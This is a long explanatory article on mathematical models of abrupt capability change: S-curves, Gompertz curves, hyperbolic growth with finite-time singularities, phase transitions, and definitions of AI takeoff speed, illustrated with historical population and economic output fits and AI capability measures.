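# Formal models of abrupt capability change: phase transitions, finite-time singularities and S-curves

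## Growth equations and what counts as abrupt change

Formal models of abrupt capability change describe mathematically how a technology's abilities can change greatly in a short time. Three families are in common use. Logistic growth, or the S-curve, rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. Hyperbolic growth accelerates so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. A phase transition is a change of state at a threshold, as when water freezes. The models come from the study of populations, economies and materials. Forecasters now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree about how fast progress will be and how much warning there will be.

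### The growth equation

Many of these models start from one line:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here A is the capability measure that the model tracks over time, such as a benchmark index or computing efficiency. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and the function f gives that speed for each level of A. This form assumes that how fast a technology improves depends only on how good it already is, so the calendar date, the research budget and everything else matter only through A.

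In the simplest growth equation, dA/dt = kA, the speed of growth is proportional to the level A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates it with an animal population, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. The solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level.

Two quantities describe the pace of any such curve. The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is the proportional increase per unit of time, and the doubling time is how long A takes to double. Under exponential growth both are constant, with a growth rate of k and a doubling time of about 0.69/k. With k at 10% a year, A doubles in 6.9 years, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. An exponential therefore never speeds up in proportional terms, although people often use the word to mean "explosive". This makes it a good reference case for sorting other curves by whether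 their doubling times lengthen or shrink.

Economists usually get those other curves by raising A to a power, dA/dt = kA^r, where the growth exponent r determines the shape. With r = 0 the curve is a straight line, with r = ½ it rises as the square of time, and with r = 1 it is the exponential again. Above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

### S-curve, hyperbola and phase transition

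Multiplying the exponential growth rate kA by the factor (1 − A/K) produces an S-curve, described by dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is far below the ceiling K, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the factor shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. The absolute rate of increase peaks at the inflection point, where A = K/2.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth exponent r is above 1. If r = 2, for example, then dA/dt = kA². Doubling A doubles its proportional growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve has a finite-time singularity, a date at which A becomes infinite. The model must stop applying by that date, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects A to become infinite in reality.

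Freezing water is an example of a phase transition. Water stays liquid as it cools from 10 °C to 1 °C, then turns to ice around 0 °C. In physics, the control parameter is the condition that someone varies, here the temperature. The order parameter is the quantity that shows which state the system is in, here how regularly the molecules are arranged.

The S-curve and the hyperbola describe change over time, so a forecaster who has fitted the constants can use either curve to predict dates. A phase transition describes change as a condition, such as temperature, varies. Water freezes at 0 °C, but predicting when a glass of water will freeze also requires knowing how fast the freezer cools it. Similarly, if an AI ability appeared at a certain scale of training, predicting when would require a forecast of how training will grow.

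The following chapters use a numerical example in which a capability A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. The exponential follows dA/dt = 0.1A. The logistic has a ceiling of 10 and a k of 0.111, chosen so that its growth rate also starts at 10%. The hyperbola follows dA/dt = 0.1A² and diverges in year 10. Each cell below gives the level of A, with the growth rate at that moment in brackets.

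| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbola (diverges in year 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (10%) | 1.00 (10%) | 1.00 (10%) |
| 2 | 1.22 (10%) | 1.22 (9.8%) | 1.25 (12.5%) |
| 5 | 1.65 (10%) | 1.62 (9.3%) | 2.00 (20%) |
| 9 | 2.46 (10%) | 2.32 (8.5%) | 10.00 (100%) |

At year 2, all three curves lie within 3% of one another. At year 5, the exponential and the logistic still differ by less than 2%, although the exponential has no limit and the logistic will never pass 10. Few real measures of capability are precise enough to distinguish the two at that point. The hyperbola has risen above both by then, and most of its growth comes in the final year.

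### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Is the hyperbola in the table abrupt? That depends on the definition, and writers on the subject use at least four.

One kind of abrupt change is a true jump, in which a new reading is far above what the earlier trend would have led people to expect. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in years of past progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. On this scale, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight, but they show no clear advance in cost-effectiveness.

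The size of a jump also depends on which curve people expected to continue, so a forecaster using the wrong curve will see jumps that a better curve would have predicted. The SS Great Eastern, a giant civilian ship of the nineteenth century, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential extrapolation of Royal Navy warship sizes, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

"Abrupt" can also mean a fast but continuous rise. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though no point on its face is much higher than the points a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Climate science has a similar definition. The *Annex VII Glossary* of the Intergovernmental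 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) counts a change as abrupt if it is substantially faster than the typical rate in the system's history. By that standard, the hyperbola in the table is abrupt by year 9, when it grows ten times as fast as it did at the start, even though it never jumps.

A break in trend is a change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in the level. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. A jump and a break can also happen together, as in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend and average progress in the record went from 16 mph a year to 129. Confirming a break takes several more measurements than detecting a jump, which needs only one.

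Finally, a change can count as abrupt because something crosses a threshold. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a simple case called linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly from a very low start. Observers are bad at noticing differences far below human level, so the machines seem to stand still for a long time before they pass through the narrow human range and exceed it. Their progress never accelerates, and it looks abrupt only because observers compare them with humans.

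A tipping point is a different kind of threshold. The IPCC defines it as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The system itself behaves differently after crossing it, as in a phase transition. A claim that AI "will cross a threshold" could refer to either kind of threshold, and the two require different evidence.

### A precise test for slow takeoff

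For years, arguments about AI "takeoff", the transition from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence, were vague in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. It remained unclear when a takeoff starts or ends. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion that can be checked against economic data, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes in full. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

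"Slow" is a technical term here, and even growth towards infinity can count as a slow takeoff. If A in the running example were world output, it would double from 1.25 to 2.5 between years 2 and 6, before its first one-year doubling, from 5 to 10, began in year 8. A hyperbola fails the test for a slow takeoff only if its growth exponent is above 3.

AI can also improve smoothly while world output fails the test. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, helps explain why. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to match human output, which together with a little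 human growth is just enough to double world output and pass the test.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. Over the preceding four years, AI added only about an eighth to the total, so the economy fails the test, even though AI output grew exponentially in both cases. The criterion is precise about world output, which can accelerate sharply when a smoothly growing part overtakes a large, slow-growing one.

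Past growth has also failed Christiano's test a few times. AI Impacts looked for periods when world output doubled in n years without having previously doubled within 4n years. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also met the condition over the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but this case is less certain because estimates for that period are sparse. If the estimates are roughly right, a takeoff that fails the test would be rare but would have precedents.

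### What people have meant by "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life could not go on as before. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" since then, several of which contradict each other.

Some definitions of "singularity" describe a growth curve. The word can mean accelerating change in general, or technology that speeds up its own improvement. It can also mean infinite progress in finite time, which is the only use that matches the mathematical term. Sandberg finds that few people, if any, think this plausible. A fourth meaning is the inflexion point of a giant S-curve, where progress begins to slow down. That point may already have passed. D. J. LePoire fitted an S-curve to the history of physics and put its midpoint at 1925.

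Other uses of "singularity" refer to an event or outcome. One is an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems design still smarter ones. Another is the emergence of superintelligence by any route. A third is a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as a world in which artificial minds succeed humanity. Sandberg also lists a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection increases both payoffs and instability until a crisis ends the old dynamics. The remaining use is a prediction horizon, beyond which people today cannot foresee anything.

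Data do not always settle which curve to use. Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and found that a large S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Ray Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Sandberg also thinks the word "singularity" has been damaging, because critics assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

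### Choosing the measure

All of this depends on what A stands for. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so it is also correct to say that the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

Later chapters repeatedly use two measures of AI capability. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluation organisation METR explains how it estimates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which that curve crosses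 50%. It measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system works on its own. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a person can do in two hours, since most jobs are messier than METR's tasks and need more context.

The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with which the research organisation Epoch AI puts models on a single scale using scores from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI estimates all of them together from the equation

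expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary: Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

A benchmark's slope affects how abrupt progress looks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Models that improve at a steady pace would therefore seem to change much more abruptly on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

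According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that relation held, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon would describe the same progress. Whether growth counts as superexponential can therefore depend on the scale. Ord points out that a finite-time singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without bound before some date, its logarithm does too.

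## Logistic growth and S-curves

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the S-curve in 1838 to describe populations that run short of resources. Forecasters now fit it to sales, epidemics, energy use and chip designs, usually to try to predict where growth will stop.

### The logistic equation

Suppose A would grow at a constant rate g if nothing held it back, but there is room only up to a ceiling K. The simplest assumption is that the growth rate falls in a straight line as A fills that room, from g when A is near zero to nothing when A reaches K:

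(dA/dt)/A = g(1 − A/K)

Multiplying both sides by A gives the logistic equation, dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K). (Writing g instead of k keeps the growth constant apart from the ceiling K.)

One way to solve it is to follow the ratio A/(K − A), which compares the room already filled with the room still empty. A little algebra shows that this ratio grows exponentially at rate g for the whole life of the curve, even while A itself is slowing down. Turning the ratio back into A gives

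A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)·e^(−gt))

where A₀ is the starting level. The logistic equation also shows why the inflection point comes at K/2. Multiplied out, its right-hand side is gA − gA²/K, a parabola that equals zero at A = 0 and again at A = K, and peaks halfway between them.

In the running example, A starts at 1, K is 10 and g is 0.111. The ratio of filled to empty room starts at 1/9 and reaches 1 at the inflection point. Growing ninefold at rate g takes 19.8 years, so A reaches the inflection point, at 5, near year 20. A is then gaining 0.28 a year, its maximum. Its proportional growth rate has already fallen from 10% to 5.6%, because under a logistic that rate declines from the start.

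The curve is symmetric about this point, so A takes 20 years to go from 1 to 5 and another 20 to go from 5 to 9. By year 40, the exponential has reached 55. The same limiting factor can also turn growth that starts out faster than exponential into an S-curve.

### Spread among adopters

Technologies follow S-curves for at least two reasons. One is that people copy each other. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field by 80 researchers and practitioners, compares the spread of an innovation to an epidemic, with communication in place of contagion. Sales are slow at first because few people own the product and can recommend it, and they slow again later because few people are left to persuade. New sales depend on meetings between owners and non-owners. If people mix at random, the number of these meetings is proportional to F(1 − F), where F is the share of people who already own the product,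 and this gives the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1.

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied the logistic curve to the replacement of an old method by a new one. They assumed that once the new method has a few percent of the market, it will eventually replace the old one completely. Its market share f then follows f/(1 − f) = e^(g(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the date when it has half the market. Plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, f/(1 − f) is a straight line, so a forecaster can extend the line from early data to estimate when the new method will reach a given share. Going from 10% to 90% of the market takes about 4.4/g years. Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well.

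Unlike most S-curve forecasts, their model does not require an estimate of the ceiling, which is 100% of the market. But its assumption that the substitution runs to completion can fail, because a third method may displace the second before then.

A logistic also needs some owners to begin with, because nobody can copy a product that nobody has. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). With F now the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, his equation is

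dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The constant p covers innovators, who buy regardless of what others do, and q covers imitators, whose purchases depend on how many people have already bought. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic. If q is zero, sales are highest on the first day and decline from then on, so there is no S-curve. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38 per year, for example, sales peak after about six years, when 46% of the eventual buyers have bought.

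Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, the pattern has since recurred across many products and countries. That record probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because a product that never took off leaves no curve to fit. The model also treats the number of eventual buyers as a constant, which must be estimated. Later versions let this number grow as knowledge of the product spreads, and *Forecasting* reports that this change significantly improves on the original.

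### Exhaustion of a technical approach

Adoption curves show how many people use a technology, and that number can rise for decades while the technology itself stays the same. Capability measures follow S-curves for a different reason, which is that any given method has a maximum performance. For example, a solar cell made from a single light-absorbing material can turn at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Early gains attract users and money that fund further gains. Progress slows once engineers have made the easy improvements and performance is close to the limit.

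Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, says logistic growth needs something that multiplies and a limited niche for it to fill. Adopters clearly meet both conditions. A technical approach often has a real limit, but it also needs something that multiplies, such as research budgets that grow with past success. Even then, the proportional growth rate may not fall linearly as the niche fills, as the logistic equation requires. Modis also accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as evidence in itself. He recalls suggesting to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, that anything that grows will fit a logistic, and Marchetti agreed, provided that the thing had a beginning and an end.

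### The Gompertz curve

Other S-curves slow down differently. The best known is the Gompertz curve, which researchers have used for the growth of tumours:

(dA/dt)/A = c·ln(K/A)

Here the growth rate falls by the same amount each time A doubles. With the running example's ceiling of 10 and initial growth rate of 10%, the rate is 10% when A is 1, 7% at 2, 4% at 4 and 1% at 8.

This makes the curve asymmetric, with its inflection at K/e, or 37% of the ceiling, instead of at half, and a slow approach to the ceiling. In the example, the Gompertz curve passes its inflection in year 19, at almost the same time as the logistic, but with A at only 3.7. It then takes until year 71 to reach 9, which the logistic reached in year 40.

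The choice of curve affects any estimate of the ceiling based on the inflection point. If growth was fastest at 3.7 and the true ceiling was 10, a forecaster who assumed a logistic would double 3.7 and predict a ceiling of 7.4.

### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The table below compares two logistic curves with ceilings of 10 and 1,000. Both start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year.

| Year | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 1,000 | Gap |
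|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 7.6% |
| 15 | 3.70 | 4.47 | 21% |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.36 | 45% |
| 40 | 9.04 | 52.0 | 475% |

By year 10 the first curve has covered a quarter of its range, yet a measurement error of 10% would hide the difference between the two curves. In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster does not know the initial growth rate either. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and initial growth of 9.3% stays within about 2% of the first curve for all ten years. Only the decline in the growth rate reveals the ceiling, and a slightly lower rate from the start looks much the same as a rate that has begun to fall.

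Epidemiologists met this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) notes that the ceiling can be estimated only once the data no longer follow an exponential. Even a visible slowdown may not be enough. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. The fit gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would bring cases to a peak, and a 74% chance that they would only slow the spread before a second exponential phase. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April.

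Better data would not have solved this. When Castro and colleagues generated artificial data with no errors, the data from the growth phase were still consistent with a wide range of futures. Their model is more complicated than a logistic, which can only level off towards a ceiling, but real technologies need not follow a logistic either.

Outside knowledge of the limit can help a great deal. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But local mosquitoes become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Estimates that fixed the turning point in advance converged as data came in, and they were more accurate when the assumed date was closer to the real one. In technology, a known physical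 limit, like the one on solar cells, could constrain forecasts in the same way.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested how accurately a logistic fit estimates a curve's ceiling when only part of the curve is visible. They generated points from known logistic curves, added random errors, and ran some 35,000 fits, varying the portion of the curve and the size of the errors. Their rule of thumb is that with at least half the curve visible and errors below 10% on each point, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

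This is the best case, since the simulated data came from a logistic. Some forecasters trust no estimate made before the midpoint. That rule is hard to apply while growth is under way, because knowing whether the midpoint has passed requires knowing the ceiling.

Estimates of the ceiling may also tend to be too low. Modis, who by his own count had done 15,000 to 20,000 fits to historical data, warns that fitting programs tend to level the curve off as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. That error is within the margin his simulations suggest, but the correction depends on judgement, so two careful forecasters could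 reach different ceilings from the same data.

### Successive S-curves

A technology can improve beyond the ceiling of a single approach. For example, a solar cell that stacks several light-absorbing materials has a higher efficiency limit than a cell with only one. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring how far firms have adopted AI, argues that a single logistic curve with a fixed ceiling will be too low for technologies such as electricity and computing, where each wave began before the previous one had finished.

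Overlapping logistic waves can add up to a steady exponential. Suppose each wave has g = 0.2, a ceiling ten times as high as the previous wave's, and a midpoint 23 years later. Each wave levels off, but their sum stays within 6% of an exponential growing at 10% a year. Someone who saw only the total would have little reason to suspect that it was made of S-curves.

The exponential in this example comes entirely from the size and timing of the waves. If each wave were as large as the last, the total would follow a straight line with ripples. If the waves first grew and then shrank, they could form one large S-curve, and Modis points out that a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones. A long run of exponential growth therefore shows that new approaches have so far arrived on time and been large enough, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that would make the next one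 arrive.

If no new waves followed the last one, the total in the same example would be about 15% below its old trend at that wave's midpoint, because the early stages of its successors would be missing. Ten years later the shortfall would be 44%. An observer would get some warning, but could easily mistake the first few percent of the shortfall for an ordinary fluctuation.

A forecast fitted to one wave can also be too low, if a new wave lifts the total past the old ceiling. Modis says that his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred during the period the data cover. If competitors launched strong products throughout that period, the forecast still holds after another launch. But a second technical approach is a new kind of event if the data cover only one, and the fitted ceiling no longer applies once it arrives.

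### A multi-logistic forecast for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as a sum of logistic waves. Their main data are the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fit has three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. The third wave is deep learning. Its fitted ceiling is about 1,665 systems, compared with 15 and 63 for the first two.

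They conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest, that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. As a check, they fitted a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. This curve also has its midpoint in 2024 and levels off around 2036.

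The 2024 peak is a prediction, since the data stop in 2023. By the study's fit, the data cover about 42% of the third wave, less than Debecker and Modis's rule requires even for an accuracy of 20%.

The study also includes fits that can be used to test its ceiling. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between them. For 2023, these three curves add up to about 770 systems, the same as the curve for the total. But their midpoints are 2017.6 for academia, 2022.8 for industry and 2021.7 for collaborations, all earlier than the total's 2024.5. The three curves level off at a combined 1,255 systems or so, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,740. Fitting the total directly therefore gives a ceiling nearly 40% higher than fitting the three groups separately and adding the results.

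At least one alternative describes the data about as well as S-curves do. The multi-logistic model, which levels off, easily beats a single exponential, but that exponential is fitted to seven decades of data that include two slumps, so its poor fit is weak evidence about growth within the current wave. The closest competitor for the total is the log-periodic power law, a formula best known from work on financial bubbles. It describes growth that accelerates with oscillations towards a critical date and, in its usual form, heads for a singularity there. The two models are effectively tied on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with scores of 168.6 and 168.9.

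Using cumulative counts is a more basic problem. Modis recommends them for things that come to an end, such as sales of one product, and advises against them for things that are here to stay, such as the internet. If researchers kept publishing AI papers at any steady rate, the cumulative number would keep rising. It would level off near 389,000, as in the fit, only if they almost stopped publishing. Fitting a logistic to these totals assumes that this will happen, and the fit can only estimate when.

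Counts of papers and systems also measure activity, which can change independently of capability. A system that greatly outperforms all earlier ones adds no more to the count than a minor variation that becomes famous. If a few large developers replaced many small ones, the number of new systems could fall while the best of them improved faster. Papers could also multiply around an approach that had stopped improving. Testing whether deep learning is nearing a ceiling requires a measure of what AI systems can do, and researchers have tried this by fitting S-shaped curves to time horizons.

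## Hyperbolic growth and finite-time singularities

Hyperbolic growth models assume that the growth rate rises with A, whereas an S-curve slows because its growth rate falls as A rises. The growth rate could rise with A if larger populations produce more ideas, or if better AI speeds up AI research. Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to thousands of years of data on population and economic output, and the fitted curves have repeatedly become infinite at a date in the twenty-first century.

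### Solving for the date

The equation is dA/dt = kA^r, with r above 1. To solve it, put A on one side and time on the other:

A^(−r) dA = k dt

Integrating from the starting level A₀ at time 0 gives

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A₀^(r−1) − (r − 1)kt

The right side falls in a straight line as time passes. The left side shrinks as A grows, and can only reach zero if A is infinite. The singular date t* is therefore the moment when the right side reaches zero:

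t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

Any moment can serve as time 0, and the growth rate at that moment is kA₀^(r−1), which already appears in the denominator. So at every point on the curve

remaining time = 1/((r − 1) × current growth rate)

In the running example, r is 2 and k is 0.1, so A = 1/(1 − 0.1t) and the singularity occurs at t = 10 years. A takes 5 years to double from 1 to 2, another 2.5 to reach 4 and another 1.25 to reach 8. After ten doublings, A is about 1,000 and the singularity is less than four days away. After twenty, A is about a million and five minutes remain.

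The table shows how the outcome depends on r when growth starts at 10% a year.

| Growth exponent r | First doubling | Length of each later doubling, relative to the one before | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 6.9 years | 100% | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 93% | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 71% | 20 years |
| 2 | 5.0 years | 50% | 10 years |
| 3 | 3.8 years | 25% | 5 years |

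With r at 1.1, the first doubling takes only about three months less than under exponential growth, but the curve diverges within a century, which an exponential never does. A small error in r can therefore move the predicted date of the singularity by decades.

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020), AI takes over its own engineering once it matches human engineers, and from then on r is 2. If AI is doubling every 18 months at that point, its growth rate is 46% a year and the singularity is about 2.2 years away (1/0.46).

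### Superexponential growth without a singularity

A power of A is only one possible form for the speed of growth f(A). Ord gives a test that works for other forms too. Climbing a small distance dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, and f stays positive so that A doesn't stall on the way, A becomes infinite at that date. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at all times. For kA^r the integral is finite whenever r is above 1. At r = 1 it increases like log A, without limit, so an exponential never becomes infinite in finite time.

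Some functions, such as f(A) = A log A, lie between the two. The growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so growth is superexponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also increases without limit, though extremely slowly, so A stays finite at every date. A follows a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

Under a slight variant, f(A) = 0.1A(1 + log A), A follows a double exponential that starts at 1 with 10% growth, like the running example. It reaches 1.91 in year 5, when the hyperbola is at 2, and 5.6 in year 10, when the hyperbola diverges. It passes 590 in year 20 and 190 million in year 30. Doublings get shorter under both curves. The hyperbola's doublings take 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, which add up to 10. Under the double exponential, the nth doubling eventually takes about 10/n years, and the sum 10/1 + 10/2 + 10/3 + ...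 grows without limit.

It is unclear how likely growth at the rate A log A is. Sandberg reports Ray Kurzweil's argument for it, which is that if a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, then its total value rises as n log n. But economists already call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because r must be exactly 1, and A log A seems even more of a special case, since raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Ord replies that it seems so special only to someone who has already assumed that f is a power of A. Nobody knows the true form of f, so evidence of superexponential growth is not enough to show that a singularity lies ahead.

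### Population and the doomsday date

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues published the best-known forecast of this kind. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, they reasoned, crowding leads to competition and slows growth, which produces an S-curve. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at supporting itself. They let the growth rate rise with a power of population and fitted the curve by least squares:

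N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is world population and t is the year. The fitted power corresponds to a growth exponent of 2.01, almost the same as in the running example. The typical error was about 7%. The fit put the singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that population would become infinite. He used the date to argue for population control, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

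The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that an invention costs the same however many people use it, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. He also assumes that for most of history better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes, so population grew in step with technology. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, and population follows a hyperbola with r = 2. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, r is still about 1.67.

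Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, comparing growth in each of 37 intervals with the population at its start. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. When he estimated the exponent r from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the years he included and how he weighted them. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This comparison supports the mechanism more directly than the world totals do, because many mechanisms could produce the same totals.

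Population growth had already slowed when Kremer published. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman (2020) reviewed the forecast in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Total population took much longer to fall below the 1960 curve. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the curve in 1994, and a physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, puts the crossing around 2000.

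The departure from the curve appeared in the growth rate before it appeared in the total. In the 1980s the curve required growth of about 2.4% a year, but Kremer's table gives 1.8%. The total was still above the curve only because population had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s. On 13 November 2026, the date of the curve's singularity, a little over eight billion people were alive.

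Kremer can explain the slowdown by relaxing the assumption that population adjusts instantly to technology. If population takes time to catch up, incomes rise above subsistence in the meantime. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise further. On this account, prosperity slowed population growth without any famine or shortage of land.

### World output

Population becomes a worse measure of the capacity to innovate once richer people have fewer children. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead studied gross world product, the total value of the world's goods and services. In 1990 dollars, his series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

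Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or a war affects all later growth. He chose the parameters that made each observation most probable given the one before, which gave a growth exponent of 1.55 with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Including output before 10,000 BC moved the median to 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent data points he used.

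Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible but not inevitable. Under the fitted model, however, the chance of avoiding one was about 1 in 10^69. That figure means little unless the model is right, and Roodman found problems when he tested it. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, while output since 1990 was low relative to them.

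The remaining-time formula gives a rough estimate of how far recent growth fell short of the fitted model. With r at 1.55 and 28 years left, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, which is only about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula puts the singularity in about 2069, more than two decades after the fitted date.

The model does worse on other measures. Using population data that now include the slowdown, Roodman got a median date of 2175, about 150 years after von Foerster's. For output per person, the median simulated path explodes by 6600 BC.

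Even so, he argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it adds one unit of each input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

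Standard growth models avoid finite-time singularities by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy. Robert Solow, who built the best known of these models, distinguished growth that eventually exceeds any limit from growth that exceeds every limit by a fixed date. The fixed-rate assumption matches the record of the richest countries better than hyperbolic growth does. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sustained acceleration.

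### The same history as a series of steps

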